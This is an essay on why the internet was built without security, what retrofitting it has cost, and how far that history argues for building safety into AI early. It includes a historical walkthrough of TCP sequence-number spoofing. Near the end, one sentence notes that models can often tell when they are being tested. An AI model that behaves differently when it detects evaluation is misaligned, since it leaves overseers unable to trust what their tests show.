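# The internet's insecure foundations as a lesson for building AI safety in early

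## Why was the internet built without security, and was there a choice?

Many people who work on artificial intelligence argue that developers should build safety into AI systems from the start, because the internet's designers left security out and engineers have been adding it slowly and at great expense ever since. This argument holds only if the internet could have been built with security and AI systems resemble it in the ways that matter.

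Security means protecting a system against people who attack or misuse it. AI safety means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through the system's own behaviour, such as when a model pursues something its developers never intended. The two overlap when someone tampers with an AI system or uses it to do damage. A network that only carries data between computers has no comparable behaviour of its own, so the internet's history applies directly to attack and misuse, but only by analogy to harm from an AI system's own behaviour.

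### Packets, protocols and a simple network

The internet sends data in small pieces called packets. The sending computer splits a message into packets, and each travels separately, carrying the addresses of the sending and receiving computers. Devices along the route pass the packets on, and the receiving computer puts them back in order. A telephone call in the 1960s held a line open from start to finish, even during silences, whereas packets from many users can share one line. This suited an era when computers were huge and expensive. Both computers must follow the same set of rules, called a protocol, for the format and order of what they send.

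In 1969, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, so that researchers at distant sites could use one another's computers. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), the ARPANET's first protocol was designed for a single, uniform network. That became a problem in the early 1970s, when the agency began building networks that ran over radio and satellite. DARPA traces this work to the armed forces' need for a mobile command-and-control network. The computer scientists Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn worked out rules that would let almost any network exchange data with any other, which led to a pair of protocols, TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) handles addresses and routes. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes a reliable connection out of packets that may arrive late,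 out of order or not at all. The specifications appeared in September 1981, and on 1 January 1983 TCP/IP became the only protocol in force on the ARPANET.

The telephone system kept its intelligence in the exchanges and had simple handsets at the ends. AT&T, which ran the American system, had fought for years to stop customers attaching anything to its phones. The internet's designers instead built a network that only forwards packets, and left everything more complex to the computers at the edges. Internet historian Janet Abbate describes the attitude in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019): attach whatever you like at the end points, "and we'll move the packets around". Anyone could connect a new kind of machine or invent a new use without asking the network's operators to change anything, but nobody in the middle checked what passed through.

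### A forged address

One attack shows most clearly what this left out. *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* reprints a paper that Bellovin published in April 1989, when he was a researcher at AT&T, with comments he added in 2004. The sending computer fills in the sender's address on a packet, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope, and IP has no way to check it. Yet popular software in UC Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system let administrators list trusted machines, and a command from a listed address ran without a password.

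One thing stood in a forger's way. Before two computers exchange data over TCP, the one receiving the call picks a starting number and sends it to the caller's stated address, and the caller has to send it back. A forger who gives a false address never receives the number. Robert Morris, who later released the first worm to spread widely across the internet, noticed that a forger could guess it. Suppose that a server S accepts commands from a trusted machine T, and that an attacker controls a third machine, X:

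1. From X, the attacker opens an ordinary connection to S and reads the starting number in the reply, say 1,000,000.
2. In one release of the Berkeley software the number rose by 128 every second and by 64 with each new connection. If the attacker acts within the same second, and nobody else connects, the next number will be 1,000,064.
3. The attacker sends S a second request, this time with T's address in the sender field. S sends the new number to T, and the attacker never sees it.
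4. The attacker confirms 1,000,064 anyway, again under T's address. S now treats the connection as T's and carries out the command that follows.

T would normally receive the stray reply and break off the connection, so the attacker waits until T is down for maintenance or floods it with requests. Following the TCP specification exactly would not have helped much. It called for a counter that advanced about 250,000 times a second, and Bellovin calculated that an attacker with careful timing could still narrow the sequence number to some 2,500 candidates. At five seconds a try, the attacker had a reasonable chance of succeeding within about two hours and was almost certain to succeed within a day. The hacker Kevin Mitnick later used the method in a real attack on the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura.

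In 2004 Bellovin revised his earlier emphasis, noting that trusting a machine by its address was a habit of the Berkeley software that no official standard had endorsed. TCP's designers had also never promised that its sequence numbers would keep intruders out; programmers had assumed it. The fault therefore lay partly in the protocols, which offered no way to verify a sender, and partly in what people built on them when they needed one. Bellovin thought the flaws in the protocols were more serious, because a protocol, unlike a buggy program, is very hard to fix once many machines and programs depend on it.

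### What the designers worried about

Timberg (2015) interviewed many of the internet's designers for *A Flaw In The Design*, the first part of the *Washington Post* series "Net of Insecurity", and found that they had planned for intruders and for war, but had not expected the network's own users to attack one another with it. The usual explanation, that they knew and trusted all their users and so gave security no thought, leaves out this planning. David Clark, the internet's chief protocol architect through most of the 1980s, told Timberg that they knew untrustworthy people existed and "we thought we could exclude them". Cerf had in mind a military network operating in hostile surroundings, but admitted that "We didn't focus on how you could wreck this system intentionally".

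Excluding people was a reasonable plan at first. The ARPANET had 37 nodes in 1973, and few institutions could qualify to join. David Walden, who helped build its first switching machines, told Xconomy that somebody would have been fired if anyone at one of the sites had misbehaved. His colleague Alex McKenzie thought of the network as a prototype that people would replace with a later one after learning from its mistakes.

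But as early as December 1973, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), a memo to the ARPANET's working group, warned of three weaknesses. People chose passwords such as their own initials, callers could dial in without identifying themselves, using phone numbers that circulated freely, and plenty of people still enjoyed breaking into systems. In the preceding weeks someone had crashed at least two major machines under suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained a privileged password on a third. The exclusion that Clark describes was already failing when the network had a few dozen nodes and TCP/IP was still being designed. Metcalfe's complaints concerned the computers and telephone lines at the edges of the network, though, and he did not ask for a different way of handling packets.

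Security still had no place on the list when Clark wrote down the design's aims years later. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, gave seven goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or the gateways between them fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. Its management can be distributed.
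5. It is cost-effective.
6. A new computer can join with little effort.
7. Its operators can account for the resources that people use.

Clark remarked in a 2013 commentary that his text does not even hint at malicious causes of failure, although the first goal sounds like protection against attack and the designers had a military setting in mind. Looking back, he found it odd that the word "security" had not come up. When he drew up a new list in 2008 for a project on a future internet, he put security first. The omission is good evidence of the designers' priorities but weaker evidence of their private worries, since Clark himself has trouble reconstructing the mindset. Some of the goals also work against security. If any computer can join easily and nobody manages the whole network, there is no central point at which to keep people out.

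### The encryption that Cerf and Kahn gave up

Cerf and Kahn considered a more secure design. Timberg reports that one answer to their military worries was to make TCP/IP require encryption, which encodes data so that only someone with the right key can read it. That would have defeated most eavesdropping. It would also have helped against forged addresses, because if S accepted only messages encoded with T's key, it would reject a message from an attacker at X who wrote T's address but lacked the key. Cerf and Kahn had abandoned the attempt by the end of the 1970s.

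One reason the internet was built without security was that encryption took a lot of computing time. In 1989 Bellovin cited a time of 2.3 milliseconds for one encryption with the Data Encryption Standard, then the US government's standard cipher, on a processor running a million instructions a second. The cipher works on eight bytes at a time, so at that speed a 1,000-byte packet would have occupied the sending computer's processor for almost 0.3 seconds, and the receiving computer's for just as long. Special hardware could encrypt faster, but every site would have had to buy it.

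Another difficulty was that two computers that had never been in contact needed a way to agree on a key, and anyone listening could copy a key sent unprotected over the network. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which avoids this problem, in the mid-1970s. Practical algorithms for it came only in 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published theirs (Leyden, 2014, *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start*).

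The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, favoured secure packet networks for the armed forces but had serious reservations about encryption on public or commercial ones. US export rules also treated encryption algorithms as military technology. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026), a mailing-list thread in which Cerf took part, Greg Skinner observed that the government was far more liberal with internet technology than with cryptography in those years, and that tighter controls might have kept the internet from becoming what it is. An internet protocol with built-in encryption would presumably have come under the stricter rules for cryptography.

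In the mid-1970s, Cerf also worked at Stanford on a classified NSA project to build a secure internet with advanced cryptographic tools. "At the time I couldn't share that with my friends," he said in an online conversation in April 2014, which chicksdaddy summarised for the website Slashdot in *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*. Secrecy alone does not explain why the internet stayed insecure, although headlines in 2014 concluded that it did. The tools came out of the NSA's own project, so secrecy did not deprive outsiders of anything they would otherwise have had, and publishing the tools would not by itself have made the computers of the day any faster.

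Users with money and security clearances encrypted their traffic anyway. The historian Bradley Fidler calls the story of the trusting designers "incomplete", because engineers began designing an encryption system for defence and intelligence users in 1973 and had it running by 1976. Yost's *Computer Security, Part 2* describes research by Fidler and Quinn DuPont on one such encryption device, the Private Line Interface, which sat between a computer and the network's switches and encrypted traffic without changing the network itself. In 1983 the military moved its computers off the ARPANET to separate networks, and according to Fidler, the classified advances never came at the right time to shape the civilian internet.

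### The identity check they refused

Obstacles kept encryption out, but a built-in identity check faced opposition on principle. In January 1972, at a seminar on operating systems at the University of Colorado, participants debated whether data crossing a network should carry credentials, a sort of caller ID. Peter Denning, a computer scientist who wanted to know who was trying to log in to his machines, told Xconomy he recalled that most of the room opposed the idea and that the right to be anonymous won. This was one academic discussion nine years before the TCP/IP specifications, so it can hardly have bound anyone.

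Clark's testimony carries more weight because of his position. In April 2026 he told Woods (2026), in *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark*, that the designers had rejected an identity mechanism in the IP layer. He said it would have ended anonymous speech and probably enforced national borders online, when "We were trying to erode sovereign boundaries." He still defends that reasoning but would now think about it longer, because states impose borders on systems that lack them and break things in the process.

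Denning believes that many present-day attacks would fail if the target knew who was behind them. He may be right, but identifying everyone would have let every government trace every speaker. A milder option existed in principle. Timberg notes that a cryptographic key can show that two messages come from the same correspondent even if nobody knows that person's legal name. But this required encryption, which Cerf and Kahn were unable to include.

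### Would a more secure internet have spread?

Cerf still wishes that he and Kahn had built encryption in, and says he can easily imagine the "alternative universe" in which encryption between users became routine. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who chronicled the risks of computing from 1985 and died in 2026, drew a harsher lesson, which people now apply to AI: "You can't add security to something that wasn't designed to be secure." Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, disagrees, at least about the 1970s. He doubts that the internet would have succeeded as it did if encryption had been required, and told Timberg, "I think they made the right call." If Green is right, the world would have adopted a lighter, insecure network instead of the secure design.

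No one can test how a different design would have fared, but in the 1980s TCP/IP did have a more elaborate competitor, the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) standards. The international bodies that set rules for industry and telephony developed OSI, with backing from the European Community, national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it failed because committees of national delegates wrote complete specifications before anyone had working programs, and the need to satisfy every party made the standards so complex that separate implementations had trouble working together. TCP/IP's engineers insisted on working implementations, and universities were already using TCP/IP. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

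OSI's defeat supports Green only in part, because OSI did not fail over security. The defeat suggests that a heavy design loses to a light one that already works, and compulsory encryption would have made TCP/IP heavier. But we can't infer from it how much heavier TCP/IP could have been and still won. Some security work did fail along with OSI. According to a partisan account on CircleID (2019), specifications from an American secure-network programme had entered the international standards, and the TCP/IP camp later borrowed much of the work without credit. One OSI standard, the X.509 digital certificate, is still a foundation of internet security.

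AUTODIN II, a planned replacement for the US military's message network, comes closer to a real test. According to a second-hand account from Steve Crocker, another early network engineer, the government chose Western Union's design over one based on the ARPANET, which officials thought insecure. The project ran into trouble, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled the contract after a study by Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, showed that ARPANET technology could meet the security needs adequately. Cerf (2025), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 69, Issue 11*, replied that this matched his recollection, although Jack Haverty, who worked for the ARPANET's builder, remembers the award of the contract differently. The military had the strongest reason of any customer to pay for security, yet it went back to the simpler network. Crocker does not say that the security requirements caused the trouble,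 and there may have been other causes.

Later protocols provide similar evidence. *SoK* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues, 2016) sorted internet protocols by how strong an attacker their designers had in mind and how complete a defence they attempted. Protocols meant to withstand every conceivable attack by a strong opponent were often hard to deploy and maintain, and operators left security features unused. The survey deliberately focused on protocols that people tend to misconfigure, so it shows how strict security can fail but not how often it does.

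David Crocker, Steve's brother and one of the developers of modern email, goes further than Green. He told Timberg that engineers do not know how to solve these problems today, so the idea that they could have solved them 30 or 40 years earlier is "silly". The intelligence agencies' experience partly supports him. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, Ricker (2026) recalls from his years at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, that proving one layer of software secure did not guarantee that the layers above it were secure, even for customers who badly wanted that guarantee. But even if nobody could have solved security as a whole, engineers might still have been able to solve part of it.

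Some protections would have been easy to add. Bellovin's main remedy for the guessing attack was to encrypt the starting number, which takes one short encryption per connection instead of one for every eight bytes of data. Even the slow processors of the 1980s could have handled that. Stating in the specification that a sender's address proves nothing would have been even easier. Abbate says few people pressed for such measures because the early network held little worth stealing or spying on. "They thought they were building a classroom, and it turned into a bank," she told Timberg. Security would have cost the researchers money and slowed their machines, and the people who needed it were not yet using the network.

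## What has adding security later cost, and how far has it worked?

In November 1988 Robert Morris, by then a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Bucknall and colleagues report that it disabled more than 6,000 computers, about 10% of those on the internet. The percentage is an estimate, because nobody kept a full list of connected machines. The internet's designers had hoped to keep out untrustworthy people, but this attack came from inside the universities they trusted.

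In May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, told a Senate committee that computers were still unsafe (Timberg 2015, "Net of Insecurity", part 3). One of them, Peiter Zatko, said that any of the seven could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He had in mind flaws in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which directs traffic between networks. The group added that technology companies had no reason to care about security, because failure cost them nothing.

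People who speak of the internet's "insecure foundations" usually mean both flaws in protocols and bugs in individual programs. A protocol flaw, such as the one Bellovin analysed that lets attackers forge addresses, exposes every program that follows the protocol correctly. Zatko's boast concerned a protocol, but Morris's worm got in largely through bugs. In one attack, known as a buffer overflow, it sent a program more text than the program had set aside memory for, and the excess spilled over and ran as instructions. A software maker can fix a bug alone by releasing a new version, but a new protocol does nothing until the computers at both ends of a connection use it.

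### Encryption for the web

The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which browsers use to fetch web pages, had no encryption, so anyone along the route could read a visitor's password or alter the page. In the mid-1990s Netscape, the maker of the leading browser, wrote the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol that encrypts data sent over TCP. In outline, it works like this:

1. The website sends the browser a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that the browser's maker trusts, has signed it.
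2. The browser checks the signature and the name.
3. The browser and the site use public-key cryptography to agree on a temporary key that an eavesdropper can't work out.
4. They encrypt everything else with that key, using a faster cipher.

This solved the problem of agreeing on a key, which had been an obstacle for Cerf and Kahn in the 1970s. SSL also left TCP/IP unchanged. Only the browser and the website needed new software, so the network's simple design, which lacked security, made it easier to add some at the endpoints.

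The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most internet protocols, took over SSL, renamed it Transport Layer Security and published it in 1999. HTTPS, the standard for using it on the web, followed in 2000. For years afterwards, few sites used it except those that took payments, which the card industry required to do so. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to certificates being expensive and hard to install, even for experts. A site without a certificate also lost almost nothing, since its visitors bore the risk.

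Three changes spread HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began giving away certificates through an automated process. A program on the server proves that it controls the site's name, then fetches and renews the certificate. Browsers started warning people about unencrypted sites. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Half of the popular sites were still unencrypted after that deadline, so the mandate can't have been enough by itself. The three changes overlapped too much for anyone to divide the credit among them. By about 2020, well over 90% of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser came over HTTPS.

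One large retrofit, HTTPS, did work, but it took about 25 years from the appearance of SSL. It protects data in transit and shows that a site really has the name in the address bar, but it doesn't ensure that the site's owner is honest or that its server software is secure.

### Routing on trust

BGP connects tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, and every network chooses its routes from the announcements it receives. If two announcements overlap, traffic follows the one for the smaller block. BGP cannot check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

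The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) began as a stopgap, and "Net of Insecurity" calls it a "quick fix". Two engineers, Kirk Lougheed of Cisco and Yakov Rekhter of IBM, sketched it over lunch in 1989, when the internet was outgrowing its previous routing protocol. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, which was trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own, and another network passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. Routers prefer the route for the smaller range of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's range was smaller than the one YouTube announced, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours.

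The main repair is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement that names the network allowed to announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the statement. That would have stopped Pakistan Telecom's announcement. But if the holder has published nothing, other networks accept announcements as before. RPKI checks only the last network on the path, so an attacker can still invent a path that ends at the rightful holder.

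Another gap is in the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names such as web addresses into numerical addresses. A forged answer sends the visitor to the wrong machine. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures to its answers, but few operators use them. The figures below for RPKI, DNSSEC and IPv6, the new version of the Internet Protocol, come from Bucknall and colleagues, who looked most of them up in October 2026.

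| Upgrade | What it adds | Standard published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic and checks the site's name | 2000 | Well over 90% of pages opened in Chrome |
| RPKI | Checks who may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | About 50% |
| DNSSEC | Signs the answers that turn names into addresses | 2005 | Under 10% |
| IPv6 | Supplies far more addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users |

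IPv6 shows how hard it is to replace the layer that everything else on the internet depends on, though it is a poor measure of security because engineers designed it mainly to get past IPv4's limit of about 4.3 billion addresses. A machine that supports only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that supports only IPv6, so early adopters had to run both. After 28 years, IPv6 has reached half of users.

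### Why repairs that work spread slowly

All four upgrades worked technically long before most people used them. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to practical and economic obstacles. The practical obstacles include the price of the work, slower connections, interruptions to service and the need to stay compatible with old machines. Staying compatible can create new holes, because an attacker may be able to force two up-to-date computers to use an old, weak version that both still support. Economic obstacles arise where an organisation could make the change but would not gain from it. Buyers also compare the price of a secure product with that of the insecure one they already have, and may refuse a price they would have paid without that comparison.

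The worst economic obstacle to adding security later is that some protections benefit their adopters only once most others have adopted them too. With DNSSEC, signing a directory entry achieves nothing until other people's computers check signatures, and they gain little from checking until most entries are signed.

Suppose that 100 networks could each adopt a protection that costs $12,000 a year and saves the adopter $200 a year for every other network that has adopted it. The first to adopt loses $12,000 a year, and a network breaks even only when 60 others have adopted. If all 100 adopt, each saves $19,800 a year and comes out $7,800 ahead. But no network gains by adopting early, so adoption can stay at zero indefinitely.

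The remedies that spread HTTPS change this calculation. If a free tool cuts the cost of joining to $2,000, a network needs 10 others to break even. If customers avoid unprotected networks and each of those loses $5,000 a year, the break-even point in the original example falls from 60 to 35. With both changes, even the first adopter does better by joining, because it loses $2,000 instead of $5,000. Requiring 61 networks to join also works, because the other 39 then gain by following. Real networks differ in size, so a few large ones can matter as much as thousands of small ones, and the makers of two or three browsers were able to change the calculation for the entire web.

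HTTPS fits the example only loosely. A site that uses HTTPS protects its own visitors regardless of what other sites do, which is probably one reason HTTPS overtook DNSSEC.

### "Patch and pray"

Software makers did not have to wait for one another, but many of them also put off security. Timberg describes an industry that rushed out features in the 1990s and sent out fixes as necessary, which critics called "patch and pray". Bill Gates told Microsoft's executives in May 1995 that he wanted every product plan to "go overboard on Internet features". The same memo mentioned security, but staff earned stock options by delivering features, and customers bore the losses when a product failed.

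L0pht found one of the results in Windows. The system accepted passwords of up to 14 characters but split each one into two halves of seven before storing it. With 26 letters to choose from, a 14-letter password has about 65 billion billion possibilities. Each half has only about 8 billion, so an attacker who cracked the halves separately needed at most 16 billion guesses, about 4 billion times fewer than for the whole password.

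In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm abused a feature of Microsoft's email program to send itself to everyone in each victim's address book. It infected an estimated 10% of the world's computers. Estimates of the damage and cleanup costs passed $20 billion, though they are rough because they depend on the value assigned to lost working time. Large customers then threatened to leave, and in January 2002 Bill Gates made security Microsoft's highest priority. The company took thousands of engineers off product development to change how it designed and built software.

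This improved Microsoft's products, although it took years, and attackers moved on to other companies' software. Old flaws also persisted after fixes were available, because new versions had to work with old ones and customers kept using the old ones. Windows XP came out in 2001, and when Microsoft ended free support for it nearly 13 years later, US government agencies were still replacing hundreds of thousands of computers that ran it. Because Microsoft controlled its products, it could decide to change them, which nobody could do for BGP, but it could not remove the copies it had already sold.

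### What AI did to the price of old flaws

Old bugs were tolerable partly because they were hard to find. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to help them secure their systems. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 flaws of every severity published in the first eight months of the year. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. If the two counts are comparable, the weekly pace more than doubled in the autumn. *A cyber-storm watch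 went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* (Ward, 2026) puts the weekly peak at 5,461, in the week of 12 October.

Days later, on 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Albergotti's *Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems* (2026) notes that the flaws were more than a decade old. Word of them had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites.

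Patching flaws in a hurry can itself cause outages. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, United and Delta Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, among others. Officials ruled out hostile governments and criminals, and the likely cause was the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* The article treats delayed flights as minor compared with the harm that patching prevents, and suggests that AI could eventually give defenders the advantage. But many small organisations and public agencies can't afford to patch quickly, as large companies can.

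AI may also force people to rework protections they have already added. Shortly before the article appeared in December, Anthropic announced that it had broken lattice cryptography, which experts had expected to withstand even quantum computers. The company said this had no practical consequences for today's systems, but HTTPS, RPKI and DNSSEC all depend on some form of cryptography remaining unbroken.

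### Has the damage grown as well?

The number of known flaws measures exposure, and most flaws never hurt anyone. In Clubic's report, the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays near 1.4%. But if the total more than doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubles, from under 700 to about 1,400. Zero Day Clock warns against calculating this share, because more organisations may now register flaws, which would raise the total but not the number listed as exploited. Additions to the US cybersecurity agency's own list of exploited flaws rose less sharply. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, found 246 by 30 September, compared with 245 in all of 2025, a pace about a third faster.

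Sources disagree about whether actual attacks are increasing. Stevenson cites a count of 1,969 data breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. An analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, linked in the Council on Foreign Relations article, shows ransomware and other destructive attacks falling in recent months by some measures. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September and found no detectable rise, though both polls came before the PHP emergency. But the head of incident response at the consultancy Kroll said attacks had increased every month in 2026. Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, notes that Kroll sells help to victims and so has an interest in the trend. Kroll also sees only the cases that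 clients bring to it.

The PHP flaws did less harm than people feared. Six days after the fixes, Hunt (2026) wrote in *Weekly Update 527* that it had taken days to find a single breach that anyone could reliably trace to the flaws. Hunt doubted that the quick response explained this, since the web is full of abandoned sites that nobody would have patched. Six days is a short time, but if attackers could easily have exploited the flaws on such sites, there would probably have been more victims by then.

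The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko expected society to cope in this way. In the abstract of his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important*, which Schneier reprinted in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, he wrote that the world was doing "remarkably well overall" and that none of the giant digital catastrophes people kept predicting had happened. He told Communications of the ACM that most of the damaging attacks would have been prevented by standard measures known for decades, such as backups, two-factor authentication and staff training. He reasoned that security had not mattered much to organisations that still did not use them. Engineers also know how to eliminate buffer overflows, which Morris's worm exploited, but he noted that they have not done so. He expected defenders to stay ahead of criminals "without radical changes in Internet and operating system architectures".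 He wanted more effort to go into recovering quickly from disasters of every kind, including a major cyberattack, which he thought would surely come some day.

Odlyzko's record on catastrophe is good so far, but his inference from what organisations spend is weaker, because it depends on those who decide on security also suffering when it fails. L0pht had told the Senate that they don't, and unencrypted websites also left the risk with their visitors. Low spending may show only that someone else bore the losses. Odlyzko also thought that messy code helped defenders, because attackers seldom got through it without making mistakes and leaving traces. AI models that find and exploit flaws faster than people can may remove some of that protection. Some losses are already large. In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, though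 such a theft may have had nothing to do with the protocols of the 1970s.

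## How is the lesson applied to AI, and where does it fit best?

People who draw a lesson for AI from the internet seldom spell out every step. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The internet's designers left out protections that they could have included.
2. Adding those protections later cost more and achieved less than including them at the start would have.
3. AI is still at an early stage, and late repairs to AI systems will be expensive for the same reasons as late repairs to the internet.
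4. Developers know which protections to build in, or can find out in time.
5. Building them in now will cost less than the harm and repairs it avoids, even counting any useful products that it delays or prevents.

The conclusion is that developers should build safety into AI systems now, and some people add that governments should require them to do so. History supports the first two premises better for protections such as encrypting TCP's starting numbers than for those such as compulsory encryption of all traffic. The other three premises are about AI and need separate evidence.

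### A figure from the Pentagon

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the internet to argue that researchers should not put off safety work on machine learning, the method behind today's AI, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The paper describes the internet as an academic tool whose designers did not have safety or security in mind, and whose protections are still incomplete after decades of patches. It also cites an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development.

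The estimate comes from a 1984 report that Frola and Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense, long before modern machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain which systems it covers, what made a decision critical or how anyone counted. It also concerns when people make decisions, not how hard those decisions are to reverse. If a team makes most of its critical choices in the first year but can easily change them in the fifth, delay does little harm.

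Another of their reasons, which doesn't depend on the estimate or the internet example, is that people need time to find the flaws in safety methods. Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map passed peer review and stood for years before someone found the mistake. This is a good reason to start research early, even if developers install the results late. Researchers published public-key cryptography in the 1970s, for example, and Netscape put it into browsers in the 1990s.

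### The closing window

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and asked three experts for advice on what to do instead. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), treats the internet as a case of path dependence. An early choice shapes later ones because people build on it, until changing it is harder than putting up with it. The report adds that lawmakers can act effectively only during a limited "policy window". By 2002 the internet involved commercial service providers, governments and copyright owners as well as its users, and according to the report, the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

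The proposals do not endorse any particular law. They mostly aim to produce information: companies would publish their safety practices, outsiders would test models, the law would protect whistleblowers, and developers would report harmful incidents. These measures suit a period when nobody is sure which protections AI needs, because they are useful even if today's guesses are wrong.

Their historical evidence is weaker than their proposals. Their main example of a missed opportunity is the Morris worm, which got in largely through bugs that software makers could fix without changing any protocol. They also cite a 1976 article that recorded 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. But the passage they quote blames disorganised operating systems, and the ARPANET had only a few dozen nodes at the time, so few of those losses can have involved the network.

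Their figures for what the missed opportunity now costs are inconsistent. They put the damage to the United States at "millions of dollars annually" in one sentence and consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP in the next, which is $270 billion to $1.2 trillion a year for an economy of about $30 trillion. Even if "millions" means several hundred million, the lower GDP estimate is hundreds of times larger. Neither figure separates the losses that early security would have prevented from those due to fraud, careless users or ordinary bugs, so neither measures the cost of acting late.

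Bommasani and colleagues concede that AI differs from the internet, because developers can test a system in isolation and have more control over its deployment. They hold that the principle of anticipating harm still applies. It does, but the difference weakens the premise that late repairs will be expensive. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or replace it for every user at once, which nobody could do with BGP. It can't do so with copies that people have already downloaded, and a safer replacement may be hard to make, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that short patches do not rid a learned system of its errors. Isolated testing may also miss behaviour that appears in real use, since Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

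The paper appeared as a draft in March 2025, and the final version summarises the criticism from more than 60 responses. Some critics objected to the other two main case studies, tobacco and energy, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing. Others said the cases did not cover enough policy failures. The choice of cases is a problem, because the paper selected moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Such cases can't show how often early rules help, since they leave out the times when early rules did harm or lawmakers were right to wait.

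Seat belts, one of their shorter examples, count against the need to build safety in from the start. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, decades after cars came into mass use, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. By a federal estimate, belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Carmakers could add them one model at a time, and a belt protected its wearer whether or not other cars had them.

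David Clark, who was working on the internet when the chance to act early passed, agrees with the California report about timing. He told Woods (2026), in *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*, that regulators "came too late to the party" and knew too little to do the job. A few months earlier, he had told Woods that the conversation about regulating the internet began 15 or 20 years later than it should have, and that he was glad to see it start sooner for AI. His testimony is good evidence that people should have talked earlier, but it does not show that earlier rules would have worked. If regulators knew too little when they arrived, they would probably have known even less 15 years before.

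Clark's practical advice is to settle how AI agents identify themselves, what they can do to the people they deal with, and whether anyone can sue when an agent causes harm. He also regrets that the internet's designers never worked out how money would move through their decentralised system, which left companies such as Facebook to solve the problem for their own profit.

### Do late repairs always cost more?

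Software engineers have long held that the longer an error stays in a program, the more it costs to fix. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of this rule to Barry Boehm's 1981 book and his related works. A later table listed nine sources for the rule, but only Boehm's book was based on data from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

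They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had recorded when each error entered the project, when someone removed it and how much working time the removal took. Older studies had reported that costs rose as much as a hundredfold before a large program even reached its customers. The median times in the new data look very different:

| Where the error arose | Time to fix at an early check | Time to fix at a late test |
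|---|---|---|
| Requirements (what the software must do) | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |

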